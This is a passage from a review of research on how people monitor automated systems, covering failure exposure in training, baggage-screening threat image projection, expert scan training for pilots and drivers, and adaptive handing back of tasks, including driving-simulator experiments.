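Reichenbach and colleagues describe two opposing feedback loops. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does them no harm, so they check even less. A failure starts the opposite loop, in which people trust the aid less and check it more, and a single failure has a stronger effect than a single success.

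The students' ratings of their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking the aid even as they came to trust it again, opening nearly all of the necessary readings for the full two hours. A trainer who used a trust questionnaire to decide when people needed a refresher would therefore have called these students back too early.

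Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects usually develop over months and years at work, while a laboratory has to simulate them in a couple of hours. An airline pilot might practice failures in a simulator every six months and see thousands of correct mode labels in between. The two-loop theory suggests that checking would eventually decline over such a long run of successes, but the AutoCAMS experiments are too short to show when.

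The setting matters too. The students knew they were in an experiment, had heard that the aid might fail, and had faults to deal with every few minutes. An operator on a quiet night shift may have no alarm to check for days, and would have to remember a failure from training without a reminder.

### Can exposure make people check too much?

Experiencing failures in training could also make people more likely to distrust reliable automation. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people already often underestimate the reliability of good but imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and judge each error harshly.

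Feedback may add to the problem. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which participants used automation whose reliability changed over time and received immediate feedback on their performance. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. If this applies more widely, showing people their failures makes them more suspicious without making them better at judging when to be suspicious. But the experiment measured trust through ratings, and the AutoCAMS students' ratings were a poor guide to how much they checked.

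The AutoCAMS results are more reassuring. Students who had experienced an early failure made additional checks but did not take significantly longer to accept or reject a diagnosis. They also went back to trusting the aid when it worked.

Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid missed two of ten faults in training and two of 14 in the test, so training gave people a roughly accurate idea of how often it would fail. An aid in a real plant might miss one fault in 1,000. Someone who kept checking it as if it missed one in five would waste a lot of effort, and would probably soon stop.

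Trainers cannot easily avoid exaggerating how often the automation fails. At a realistic rate of one missed fault in 1,000, a trainee would have to work through about 2,000 faults to experience two misses. The practical alternative is to show trainees more failures than they will meet at work and tell them so. But that relies partly on telling people about reliability, which did not work well for the students who only received a warning.

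### Inserting failures into real work

An employer can continue the exposure after training by inserting artificial events into the work, instead of trying to make the effect of training last. Airport baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb or gun in their X-ray images, and when targets are that rare, people become less inclined to report one and so miss more of them. Many airports do this with software that occasionally adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. The method is called threat image projection, and many countries require it.

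Screening differs from the other tasks covered here because the screener, not a machine, does the searching. But screeners and people who monitor automation both have to keep looking carefully even though almost every check finds nothing.

In the SEEV model, projected images should raise expectancy, because a search now has a reasonable chance of finding something. They also raise the value of looking, since a missed image has consequences for the screener. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports record each screener's hit rate, the proportion of projected threats the screener detects. Under EU rules, when a screener's hit rate is too low, many airports require the screener to complete remedial training and pass a test before resuming work. The results also give screeners regular feedback,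 which they would otherwise rarely get.

Screeners detect most of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cite earlier figures of about 80% and 90%. These figures don't show that projection improves detection. That would require comparing these screeners with similar screeners who work without projected images, or with the same screeners before the airport introduced the images, and testing detection in both conditions on threats that are not part of the system. The case for improvement rests mainly on the known harm to detection when targets are rare and on research that links feedback to motivation and performance. This evidence makes a benefit plausible but doesn't establish its size.

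A high hit rate could also be misleading if the projected images are easy to recognize as fakes. Software may make a weapon seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above neatly packed clothes. Other images are technically sound but show something no attacker would do, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. To find out how common these problems were, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from the airport where they worked.

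The screeners judged that the software had visibly misplaced or misaligned the threat in 24% of the images, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. These problems were much more common when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag or suitcase (8%).

This matters for security because screeners who learn to look for signs of a fake may get better at finding projected threats without getting better at finding real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on observation and interviews, in which screeners recognized some of the projected images because they looked artificial.

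The 34% figure probably overstates how often this happens at work. The screeners in the rating study knew that every image contained a projected threat, could have the software mark it with a red frame, and had just spent an hour learning about the possible errors. When asked simply whether an image looked artificial, they said it did for only 14%. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that projection still serves its purpose, because about two-thirds of the images look realistic, but that airports should reduce the number of flawed ones. That seems a fair judgment of the images, although realism alone can't show that the method works.

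Baggage screening suits this method unusually well, because a screener who reports a projected gun loses only a little time and the bag is unaffected. An airline could not safely show pilots a false mode label on a passenger flight, because the pilots might act on it. A carmaker that made its cars drift out of their lanes to test drivers would cause the accidents it wanted to prevent. Control rooms may be more suitable than planes or cars, as long as operators find out that a fault is artificial before they shut anything down and the artificial readings never hide real ones.

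## Can people be taught to scan like experts?

Failure exposure gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't teach them which instrument to look at next or how long they can safely leave one alone. Scan training tries to teach this by showing learners a skilled person's scan pattern, which is the order and timing of their eye movements over a set of instruments or a road scene.

People have limited insight into where they look, and experts asked how they scan sometimes describe a strategy they did not use, as Emhardt, Kok and colleagues (2023) explain in *Visualizing a Task Performer’s Gaze to Foster Observers’ Performance and Learning*. Trainers therefore record experts with an eye tracker rather than rely on their descriptions.

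### From an expert's eyes to a lesson

The trainer divides the display into areas, usually one for each instrument, and uses the experts' recordings to build a model scan. The model can include the share of time the experts spend on each area, the order in which they look, and the longest they go without checking any one area. Learners study the model, then do the task while an eye tracker records their eye movements. The trainer then shows them where their scan differed from the model.

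In *Improving Airline Pilots' Visual Scanning and Manual Flight Performance*, Lefrançois, Matton and Causse (2021) built a model of efficient scanning from the pilots who flew a simulated approach most accurately. For each of nine areas in the cockpit, they calculated these pilots' average share of looking time and treated anything within two standard deviations of it as efficient. If the accurate pilots averaged 12% on the speed indicator, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the efficient range would be 8% to 16%.

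The model also included the accurate pilots' four most common sequences. Three were short, such as looking from the speed indicator to the attitude indicator (which shows whether the airplane is pitched or banked) and back. In the fourth, pilots checked speed, engine thrust, and the airplane's sideways and vertical position, returning to the attitude indicator after each. The four sequences made up a little over half of the accurate pilots' scanning, but only about a fifth of that of pilots who failed to stabilize their approach.

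Trainers can teach a model scan in several ways:

- A gaze replay is a video of the task with a moving mark that shows where the expert was looking.
- A written rule gives the learner a limit or a sequence to follow. The FAA's manual for pilots, quoted in *Display on Demand Method Increases Time Spent Looking Outside the Cockpit*, recommends spending no more than a quarter to a third as much time looking inside the cabin as outside.
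- Feedback after the event compares the learner's own recording with the model.
- A prompt changes where people look during the task. A flight instructor may call out "Look outside" or hold a map in front of the instruments.

*Display on Demand* describes a more automatic form of prompting, in which the instruments stay hidden until the student asks to see them. The 21 student pilots in the study spent more time looking outside. Prompts can also continue after training. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, studied a system that supports surveillance operators based on where they are looking. But a prompt can change people's gaze without teaching them anything, so researchers have to test training after the prompts stop.

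### The airline pilots

Lefrançois and colleagues first had 20 professional airline pilots each fly a manual approach in a full-flight simulator. The pilots who did not stabilize their approach looked at some instruments too much or too little. The most accurate pilots made shorter fixations, and more of them, on the important flight instruments.

Fourteen of the pilots returned about ten months later for a short training program and another manual approach. Seven of them saw charts of how accurately they had flown in the first session and how they had divided their time among the nine areas, alongside the accurate pilots' figures. They also watched a two-and-a-half-minute recording of their own gaze, from 2,500 feet to touchdown, and a matching one of a pilot who had flown very accurately.

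The remaining seven pilots served as a control group and got general advice on how to monitor. They watched a standard training video about maneuvers and where to look during them, then a video of an approach from the pilot's point of view, with nothing to show where the pilot was looking. Because the control group was also taught about scanning, the comparison is stricter than one with untrained pilots.

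Lefrançois and colleagues found that, after the training, the pilots who had seen the gaze data flew better than the control group and had begun to scan more like the most accurate pilots. This is encouraging because many studies of scan training measure only gaze. But there were only seven pilots in each group. They also flew in the same session as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted.

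The study also can't show that the new scan caused the better flying. The trained pilots, unlike the control group, had seen how far they strayed from the correct path and speed in the first session. A pilot who learns that he landed too far down the runway may correct this without changing where he looks. To isolate the effect of the gaze data, the researchers would have had to show both groups their flying errors.

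Results were less encouraging for 23 novice pilots, who watched a training video either with or without a replay of an expert's gaze. Those who saw the expert's gaze began to scan more like experts, but their manual flying did not improve. The airline pilots may have benefited more because they already knew how to use the information, or because they received feedback on their own flying as well as a replay.

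Both groups of pilots flew by hand. A pilot who flies by hand needs the speed reading to set the thrust, so a better scan can directly improve the flying. With the autopilot on, the airplane stays on course whether or not anyone checks the instruments, so a better scan has no visible benefit until something fails. The experiment with airline pilots had no automation to supervise and no unannounced failure to catch.

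### Gaze replays in other fields

Education researchers call gaze replays "eye-movement modeling examples". Emhardt and colleagues reviewed 78 experiments that used them, in subjects such as medicine, sports, aviation and reading. They counted how many experiments found an improvement in where people looked and how many found an improvement in task scores.

| Measure | Experiments that tested it | Experiments that found an improvement |
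|---|---|---|
| Gaze right after training | 42 | 40 |
| Score right after training | 58 | 41 |
| Gaze at least a day later | 17 | 14 |
| Score at least a day later | 21 | 13 |

Replays almost always changed where people looked, but they improved scores less reliably. In four experiments, people scored worse right after training with a replay than without one. These counts do not show how large the improvements were. The review included only published work, so unpublished failures could make replays seem more reliable than they are.

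An earlier meta-analysis of 25 studies, *Using eye movement modelling examples to guide visual attention* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), found that replays significantly improved both attention and learning. Most of this research, though, tests learning by having people answer questions or do a similar task again. It seldom tests whether they notice a rare fault in a system that usually works.

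Whether replays help seems to depend heavily on the type of task. Among experiments that measured scores right after training, replays helped in 74% of those on visual search and classification, but in only 17% of those on problem-solving. They helped most often (82%) with tasks that combine vision and movement, such as golf. Many of these experiments taught the "quiet eye," a steady final look at a target just before moving. People supervising automation need to do nearly the opposite and keep shifting their gaze between sources.

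Medical images are a better comparison. Litchfield and colleagues found that people identified more nodules on chest X-rays when they could see where someone else had looked. But these people knew what they were looking for and had the other person's gaze to help them during the search. Someone supervising automation has no expert's gaze to follow when a fault occurs, and may not know what the fault will look like.

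### Where a hazard could appear

Studies of driver training have been much larger. Many of them concern latent hazards, which a driver can't see yet but could predict, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked truck. An experienced driver looks at the edge of the truck before anyone appears. Researchers can test this skill by checking whether a driver looks at the right place in time, even if no pedestrian appears.

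The Risk Awareness and Perception Training program (RAPT) uses a 30- to 45-minute computer session to teach drivers where to look for hazards. Learners view pictures taken from the driver's position and click where they would look. The program then explains which places they should have checked. Pollatsek and colleagues tested newly licensed drivers in a simulator, and Pradhan and colleagues tested them on real roads. Both studies found that drivers who had taken RAPT were more likely to look where a hazard could appear.

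Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education*, reviewed 57 papers on RAPT-like and other hazard training, 42 of them about drivers. Training improved drivers' hazard perception by 0.78 standard deviations, so the average trained driver would do better than about 78% of untrained drivers. The benefits were more consistent when training required people to respond than when they only watched or listened. It is still unclear whether the benefits last or carry over to the road.

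Training might help on the road, since NHTSA, the US road safety agency, cites research in which new drivers who failed a hazard perception test were more likely to crash in the following year. But drivers who pass may also be more careful or more experienced, so training people to pass would not necessarily make them crash less.

Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, followed 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 for a year. All had just passed their road test at one of six licensing offices in California. Each office gave RAPT to everyone who enrolled one week, and only its opening test to everyone who enrolled the next.

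The trained drivers identified an average of 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterward, although some of this gain may have come from taking the same test twice. They then averaged 0.082 crashes over the year, compared with 0.089 for the untrained drivers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The results differed by sex. Trained males had significantly fewer crashes than untrained males (23.7% fewer), while trained females had 10.7% more than untrained females, which was not significant. Thomas and colleagues suggest that males had more opportunity to benefit because they drive more and faster, or that they learn better from computer programs. The difference between the sexes could also be due to chance, because it only just reached significance, earlier research had given no reason to expect it, and trained 16-year-old males crashed slightly more than untrained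 ones.

Drivers' scores on RAPT's own tests were unrelated to their crashes. Thomas and colleagues point out that clicking on a picture may be a poor measure of hazard recognition. Experienced drivers often do no better than novices on such tests, even though eye trackers show that they anticipate hazards better on the road. A driver with time to study a picture may click on the right place and still not look there in traffic.

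*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) describes a British trial that offered learner drivers a different hazard perception course and found that the offer did not reduce the collisions they reported in their first year. But only 3% to 16% of the people offered each of the trial's five programs took part, so the result is better evidence about the effect of offering voluntary courses than about the effect of the training on those who complete it.

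### Looking away for no more than two seconds

FOCAL, short for Forward Concentration and Attention Learning, teaches drivers to look inside the car for no more than two seconds at a time. A driver who needs ten seconds to find a street on a map learns to split the task into short looks and check the road in between. Unlike RAPT, FOCAL doesn't require drivers to judge where a hazard might be.

NHTSA describes three studies that tested FOCAL immediately after training, on a computer, on the road and in a simulator. In the on-road study, Pradhan and colleagues found that trained drivers took fewer very long looks away from the road. Divekar and colleagues later found in a simulator that the improvement could last up to four months.

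The best evidence comes from a randomized trial by Epstein and colleagues, which tested an enhanced version of the program on drivers aged 16 to 19 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The control group received enhanced conventional driver's education, according to HealthDay's *Skills Training Program Beneficial for Teen Drivers With ADHD* (2022). For a year after the training, cameras in the teenagers' own cars recorded both the driver and the road.

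The researchers counted long glances and crashes per "g-force event," a sudden movement of the car such as hard braking. The rate of long glances was 18.3% in the trained group, about a quarter lower than the control group's 23.9%. (The trained group's rate was 76% of the control group's, not 76% lower, as NICHD, the US child health institute, describes it.) The rate of crashes and near-crashes was 3.4% with the training and 5.6% without it.

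This is stronger evidence than a change in gaze alone, because the trained drivers also had fewer dangerous outcomes during ordinary driving. However, most of these outcomes may have been near-crashes, and their rate was calculated per sudden movement rather than per mile. The trial studied teenagers with particular trouble maintaining attention, so experienced drivers may have less to gain.

Drivers using partial automation might find the two-second rule harder to keep. In an ordinary car, a driver who looks down for too long drifts out of the lane, which is a reminder to keep glances short. When the car steers itself, a five-second look usually has no consequences, and drivers can gradually come to believe the rule is unnecessary. None of these FOCAL studies tested whether drivers keep the habit after months of driving with partial automation.

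### What a copied scan leaves out

In *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots' expertise*, Lounis, Peysakhovich and Causse (2021) compared 16 professional pilots with 16 novices during manual landings in a simulator and found that the two groups scanned differently. The professionals may scan differently because they know more, so novices might not do better just by copying them. For example, a pilot who knows that extending the flaps slows the airplane will check the airspeed right afterward. A learner can copy this check without knowing what a normal reading would be or why this is the moment to look.

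In the SEEV model, experts' knowledge guides their gaze by determining what they expect to change and how much it matters. If something unusual happens, they revise their expectations and look elsewhere. A learner who has only memorized an expert's scan pattern has no basis for changing it. This is a serious problem for catching automation failures, which are by definition abnormal.

*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Gaze-Based Training Intervention* (2018) gives some support to this argument. Three groups of 12 drivers aged 18 to 21 each received a different kind of training, then completed four simulated drives with latent hazards while their eye movements were recorded. Drivers who only watched videos of an expert's eye movements anticipated 43% of the hazards. Those who only took RAPT, which explains where to look and why, anticipated 61%, and those who took RAPT and then watched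 the videos anticipated 85%.

Seeing an expert's gaze therefore seems to help most when people already understand what the expert is looking for. The groups were small, and there was no untrained group to show whether the videos had any effect on their own. Still, the results suggest that trainers should explain a scan before they replay it. Ahmadi, Romoser and Salmon took a similar approach in *Improving the tactical scanning of student pilots*. They combined expert commentary with exercises in which students make a mistake, learn how to avoid it and practice until they master the skill. Their training prepares student pilots for accidentally flying into cloud, when they suddenly have to rely on their instruments.

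Choosing which expert to copy is also difficult. The most accurate airline pilots made more and shorter fixations, whereas PsyPost's *Experienced pilots’ eye motions are more structured when flying* reports that more experienced pilots made fewer and longer ones. The tasks were different, so both findings may be right. *From Gaze Allocation to Scan Sequences* compared successful and unsuccessful instrument approaches by 36 licensed pilots and found that useful scan patterns change even within a single approach. A replay of one good landing may therefore be a poor guide to the next phase of flight, and a worse one to supervising an autopilot.

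Expert pilots can also be poor models for monitoring automation. Teaching the average scan of the airline pilots in the Boeing 747 study would teach people to neglect the mode labels. Better models would be people who have caught failures, such as the A320 crews who were quickest to discover the drifting airspeed readings. Lefrançois and colleagues chose their models for accurate flying, which made sense for a manual approach but doesn't identify the pilots who monitor automation best.

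A simple scanning rule could help even someone who doesn't understand it, because a person who checks every gauge once a minute cannot neglect one for ten minutes. The FOCAL trial supports this argument, since drivers need no special knowledge to keep their glances short. The argument is most convincing for failures that are obvious to anyone who looks, such as a car drifting across a lane line, and less convincing for a mode label such as VNAV ALT, which a pilot can look at and still not act on.

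People also have to be able to follow the rule. An operator who needs a second for each of 40 gauges cannot check them all every 30 seconds. Researchers told 25 lifeguards who were watching videos of a pool to scan the whole pool every ten seconds. The lifeguards could not do it, and they detected about as many hazards as when they scanned in their own way. A trainer should record whether people keep to a rule before deciding whether the rule works.

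None of the pilot or driver training experiments described here had trainees supervise automation that then failed without warning. The RAPT and FOCAL studies come closest to testing detection, because drivers meet real hazards on the road without notice, but their participants drove manually.

More recent driver research has the same limitation. In the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), hazard perception training raised average test scores from 40% to 63%, and drivers retained the skill 65 days later. According to a trial registration reproduced by Syfrah, a much larger trial began in July 2024 and aims to enroll 8,000 drivers. It assigns training in hazard perception or attention maintenance by location, and will compare these drivers' crash rates with those of drivers who receive vehicle maintenance training or their usual training. In December 2025, NHTSA sought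 approval for a study described in *Factors That Influence the Effectiveness of Hazard Anticipation and Attention Maintenance Training*.

These trials could settle whether scan training makes ordinary drivers safer. To find out whether it helps people supervise automation, researchers could use a simulation like AutoCAMS. One group would learn the checking pattern of people who had caught earlier faults, a second would also learn the reason for each check, and a third would practice for the same time without either. After a long period of faultless operation, the automated aid would miss a fault without warning. If the trained groups checked more of the relevant readings but caught the fault no more often than the third group, the training would have changed only where they looked.

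## Does handing the task back for a while restore monitoring?

Training can teach people where to look, but it can't make them need the information there, as manual work does. Adaptive task allocation uses this need by moving a task between person and machine during work, either on a schedule or in response to the person's performance or state. The hope is that people who have just done the task themselves will keep checking it after the machine takes over again.

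### Ten minutes by hand

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested temporarily handing the task back in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). They used the same three tasks as the 1993 complacency experiment and again automated only the gauges. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions.

In the middle of the second session, the researchers gave the gauges back to everyone in one group for ten minutes. In another group, they did so only for people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set criterion. The computer then took over again. In the control groups, the computer kept the gauges throughout.

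For the first 40 minutes with automation, people in every group were unlikely to notice its failures. Both adaptive groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and they caught significantly more failures after the computer took it back. This is important because the improvement lasted after they stopped being responsible for the gauges.

The last session ended about 40 minutes after the computer took the gauges back, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last a whole shift. The result is more convincing for the group in which everyone received the gauges, because people chosen for doing badly tend to do somewhat better the next time anyway, since part of their bad score was bad luck.

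Parasuraman and colleagues report how many failures people caught but not their eye movements. No light came on when a pointer shifted, so people who caught more failures had probably looked at the gauges more often. We can therefore only infer that visual sampling was restored.

Parasuraman's group later reported that adaptive automation benefited both non-pilots and pilots, including instrument-rated pilots in a general-aviation simulator. That work combined several forms of adaptation, such as automated help when people were busy, so it is weaker evidence that the ten minutes of manual work itself helps.

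### Why it might work

Doing the task may have reminded people what a fault looks like, led them to expect more faults, or relieved the monotony of a long session.

Monotony seems the least likely reason. In the earlier experiments, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, which must have been duller than doing three tasks at once. The participants in 1996 also had a target to track and fuel tanks to manage throughout.

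A change in expectations is more plausible. In the 1993 experiment, 16 faults occurred every ten minutes, and the more reliable automation missed two of them. A person who takes over the gauges for ten minutes must therefore handle as many faults as the automation would miss in 80 minutes. In the SEEV model, this should raise expectancy, and the gauges also gain value while the person is responsible for them.

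One result from 1993 seems to count against this, because people whose automation missed more faults monitored no better, despite having more chances to learn from them. But people can't learn from a fault the automation missed if they aren't looking at the gauges. People who monitor the gauges by hand have a reason to look, so they probably see most of the faults.

The handover itself may also help, regardless of what happens in the next ten minutes. Suddenly having to take a task back from a computer may keep people from settling into a fixed view of the computer. Variable reliability was thought in 1993 to have the same effect.

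The 1996 experiment can't separate these explanations, since the control groups simply carried on with automated gauges. A further experiment could vary what happens during the ten minutes:

- If people improve after monitoring the gauges by hand with no faults at all, getting back into the habit of looking is probably enough.
- If they improve after studying pictures of faults while the computer keeps the gauges, renewed knowledge is the better explanation.
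- If they improve after a rest, monotony was a bigger problem than it seems.
- If they improve only after catching faults by hand, they have probably changed their expectations.

An eye tracker would show whether the people who improved were looking more often or had become better at recognizing faults.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of human performance, based on networks of simple connected units. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability and the recovery after control returns to the operator. This is weak support for explanations based on learning, because the developers already knew the results the model had to reproduce.

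### Choosing the moment

A system that moves tasks between the operator and the automation needs a rule for when to do it. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes five types of trigger. One is a model that predicts when people will do badly. This may amount to a fixed schedule, as it did for the group in 1996 that received the gauges regardless of performance. Another is a critical event, such as the start of an attack maneuver that switches on an aircraft's defenses. Both are predictable for the operator, but neither accounts for how well a particular person is doing. Designers also have to foresee the critical events.

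The other triggers are the person's performance, physiological signals, and combinations of methods. Monitoring performance is hard to use as a trigger outside experiments. Researchers can calculate the share of failures a participant catches because they planted the failures, but a real system that could detect the faults its automation missed could just report them. Where failures are very rare, an operator might also work for years before there were enough of them to calculate that share. A designer would have to insert artificial failures, as airports do with baggage screeners, or measure performance on some other task.

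Physiological signals can be measured even when nothing goes wrong. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) describes a system under development at NASA that recorded electrical activity in the brain and adjusted the level of automation to keep the operator engaged. Pupil size could also be used, since it tends to increase with mental effort. But Hilburn found that under high traffic, pupils were about equally large whether the work was manual or automated, perhaps because they had reached their maximum size. A trigger based on pupil size could therefore fail to distinguish a busy operator from an overloaded one.

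Gaze is a more direct trigger for handing the task back than a general sign of effort, because it shows whether the person is looking at what they are supposed to monitor. But it has the usual limits of eye tracking, and the tracker sometimes fails to detect the eyes.

### Poor performance can call for opposite remedies

In 1996, people who monitored badly got a task back. In the 2009 experiment, people who performed badly had a task taken away.

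Parasuraman and colleagues had 16 young adults supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot. In each five-minute mission, participants identified targets from the drone, decided what the robot should do when it stopped, answered radio messages, and pressed a key if an icon on a map moved. Eight icons moved during each mission. In one condition, the computer took over target identification for the rest of the mission if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four moves. In a "static" condition, the computer took over at the same point regardless of performance, and in a manual condition it never took over.

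In the second half of the mission, participants noticed 22.6% of the map changes in the manual condition, 42.9% in the static condition and 57.8% in the adaptive condition. Their average workload ratings, out of 100, were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 respectively. The paper gives the adaptive condition's advantage over static automation as 54% in one place and 34% in another, but it is about 35% when calculated from the detection rates.

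It is easy to believe that automation helped overloaded people, but harder to explain why adapting it to the individual helped further. The paper reports that participants did badly enough to trigger the automation in all but four of the 64 adaptive missions, so they received almost exactly the same help, at the same time, as in the static condition. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to see what could have caused it other than chance or some unreported difference between the conditions.

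The experiment also measured whether people noticed changes on a map, not whether they caught the automation's mistakes. It is evidence that automation can free people's attention for other things, which is how they came to neglect the gauges.

How a system should respond to poor performance depends on the cause. An operator who misses things because of overload needs a task taken away, and adding work would make the problem worse. An operator who has stopped checking a reliable machine may need a task back. Detection rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a designer would also need some measure of workload.

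### The costs of switching

According to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013), alternating between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy because whenever people take over, give up or resume control, they have to stop what they are doing, find out the state of the task and remember who is now responsible for it.

Montgomery's experiments show how people lose track of who is responsible. In the first, 17 students kept the water in two simulated reservoirs between set limits while resetting four gauges and clicking a bar whenever it turned red. The gauges were sometimes manual and sometimes automated. In some conditions, the students decided when to switch. In others, the computer automated the gauges when performance dropped, and either the student or the computer decided when to return to manual control.

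Students performed best overall when the computer turned the automation on and they turned it off. The computer based its decision on performance at both the reservoirs and the other tasks. But the better performance depended on leaving the gauges automated much of the time. Students also made more mode errors (responding to gauges the computer was handling) when the computer started the switch to automation, and they made the most when it controlled switches in both directions.

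A system that reassigns tasks based on performance can also oscillate. Suppose it returns a task whenever a person's detection rate falls below 70% and automates the task again as soon as the rate rises above 70%. Someone who performs at around 70% would keep gaining and losing the task, and would spend much of the time working out whether they had it.

In a second experiment, Montgomery tried two remedies. The first was to have the computer signal students to make the switch themselves, instead of telling them that it had done so. Two-way switching then produced proportionally fewer mode errors than a system in which the computer only turned the automation on. The second was to wait for evidence that performance was continuing to change before switching. This improved performance without heavy reliance on automation, and there were signs of fewer mode errors, though students did slightly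 worse on the secondary tasks.

### Giving the steering back to a distracted driver

Handing control back is riskier in a car than at a panel of gauges, because a driver who has stopped watching the road may not be ready to steer. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) mention an overview of 2017 car models which found that partially automated cars still commonly respond to inattention this way. They compared handing control back with the opposite design, in which the automation takes over when the driver looks away.

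Thirty-one people drove a desktop simulator at a fixed 70 km/h. Six times during each drive, a beep signaled them to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel. In the manual condition, they steered throughout. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds, and then the car steered itself. In the forced manual condition, the car steered itself until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then they had to steer. In the last two conditions, control switched back after they had looked at the screen for about 4.5 seconds. This longer delay helps prevent rapid switching when drivers only glance up.

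| Median result, except where noted | Manual | Backup | Forced manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with automated steering (overall) | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane center while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane center | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Number of drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

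The lane was five meters wide, so at the worst moment of a typical forced manual drive, the center of the car was more than half a meter outside the lane. Forced manual driving did not differ significantly from ordinary manual driving on this measure, but drivers in the forced condition steered significantly worse whenever they had control. The simulator made their task harder than necessary because the steering wheel did not turn with the automated steering. If the wheel was off-center at the handover, the car's steering angle suddenly jumped to match it.

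Neither system brought drivers' eyes back to the road. With the backup, they looked away more than in manual driving, apparently because they trusted the car to steer while they changed the CD. In the forced condition, they also seemed to look away slightly more than in manual driving, although it was designed to make them pay attention. They may have looked away partly because the experimenters scored the CD task and told them to look at the player while doing it.

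Participants in the 1996 experiment got the gauges back for ten minutes, long enough to settle into checking them, and a slow start had no serious consequences. The drivers, by contrast, got the steering back just when they were busiest, usually for a few seconds. Cabrall and colleagues refer to "clumsy automation", which adds work when people are already busy and helps little when they are not. A scheduled period of manual driving on a quiet road would be closer to the 1996 method.

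The drives had no traffic or obstacles, so the experiment shows how well people kept to their lane but not whether they would have noticed a hazard.

### The backup with obstacles in the road

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) added hazards in a further experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*. They assigned 91 students to seven conditions and analyzed the results of 89. Some supervised an automated car, some drove with one of four kinds of backup, and some drove without automation. All had to repeat numbers shown on a laptop beside the simulator during the drive, which lasted under three minutes.

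A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle blocked it after about two. The researchers programmed the automation to drive through both, as if it had failed to detect them. At the automated car's speed, drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and about two to respond to the motorcycle.

| | Supervised automation | Backup | No automation |
|---|---|---|---|
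| Time classed as visually distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| Failed to respond to an obstacle | 16 of 52 (31%) | 3 of 102 (3%) | Not reported |
| Collisions with an obstacle | Not reported | 45 of 102 (44%) | 0 of 24 |

In the first two rows, students who had to drive unless they looked away were much less distracted than students who only supervised, and far fewer of them ignored an obstacle. But they were no less distracted than students driving without automation. Using automation only as a backup therefore seems to have avoided the harm done by supervision without making drivers more attentive than usual.

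The two failure rates in the second row are not directly comparable either. For supervised automation, the researchers checked the computer's records for any steering or braking, but for the backup they relied on an experimenter's notes about whether a student who hit an obstacle had been trying to avoid it. In five more collisions, the notes did not establish whether the student was aware of the obstacle. If the student was unaware in all five, the backup's rate would be 8%, still much lower than 31%.

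The collisions are a much bigger problem. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to malfunctions in how the simulator combined its systems. In another 19, the student was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. The system classed a driver as distracted until they had looked at the screen for four seconds, so a student who looked up at a motorcycle two seconds away could not regain control in time by looking at the road. These students had noticed the hazard and decided what to do, but the handover rule stopped them. Letting drivers override the automation by steering or braking might have prevented many of these collisions.

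Two of the four backup designs took over whenever the student driving looked away for too long. The other two, meant to interfere less, also required an imminent collision or departure from the road. They steered for 17% of the time instead of 56%, and students made faster progress with them. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that interfering less did not reduce safety, because students did not spend significantly more time off the road or feel less safe. However, students with these selective systems hit obstacles in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the simpler systems. The malfunctions, or the simpler systems slowing the car more often, may explain some of the difference, but it is too large to conclude that the selective systems were equally safe.

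A software error also meant that the backup was triggered after drivers looked away for three seconds instead of the intended 1.5. At 1.5 seconds, the automation would have taken over sooner and more often, which might have reduced some risks but made it even harder for drivers to keep control.

### Sharing the wheel

With shared steering, the driver and the automation apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, instead of passing control back and forth. The driver can feel the automation's corrections and resist them. This avoids an abrupt handover and keeps the driver physically involved.

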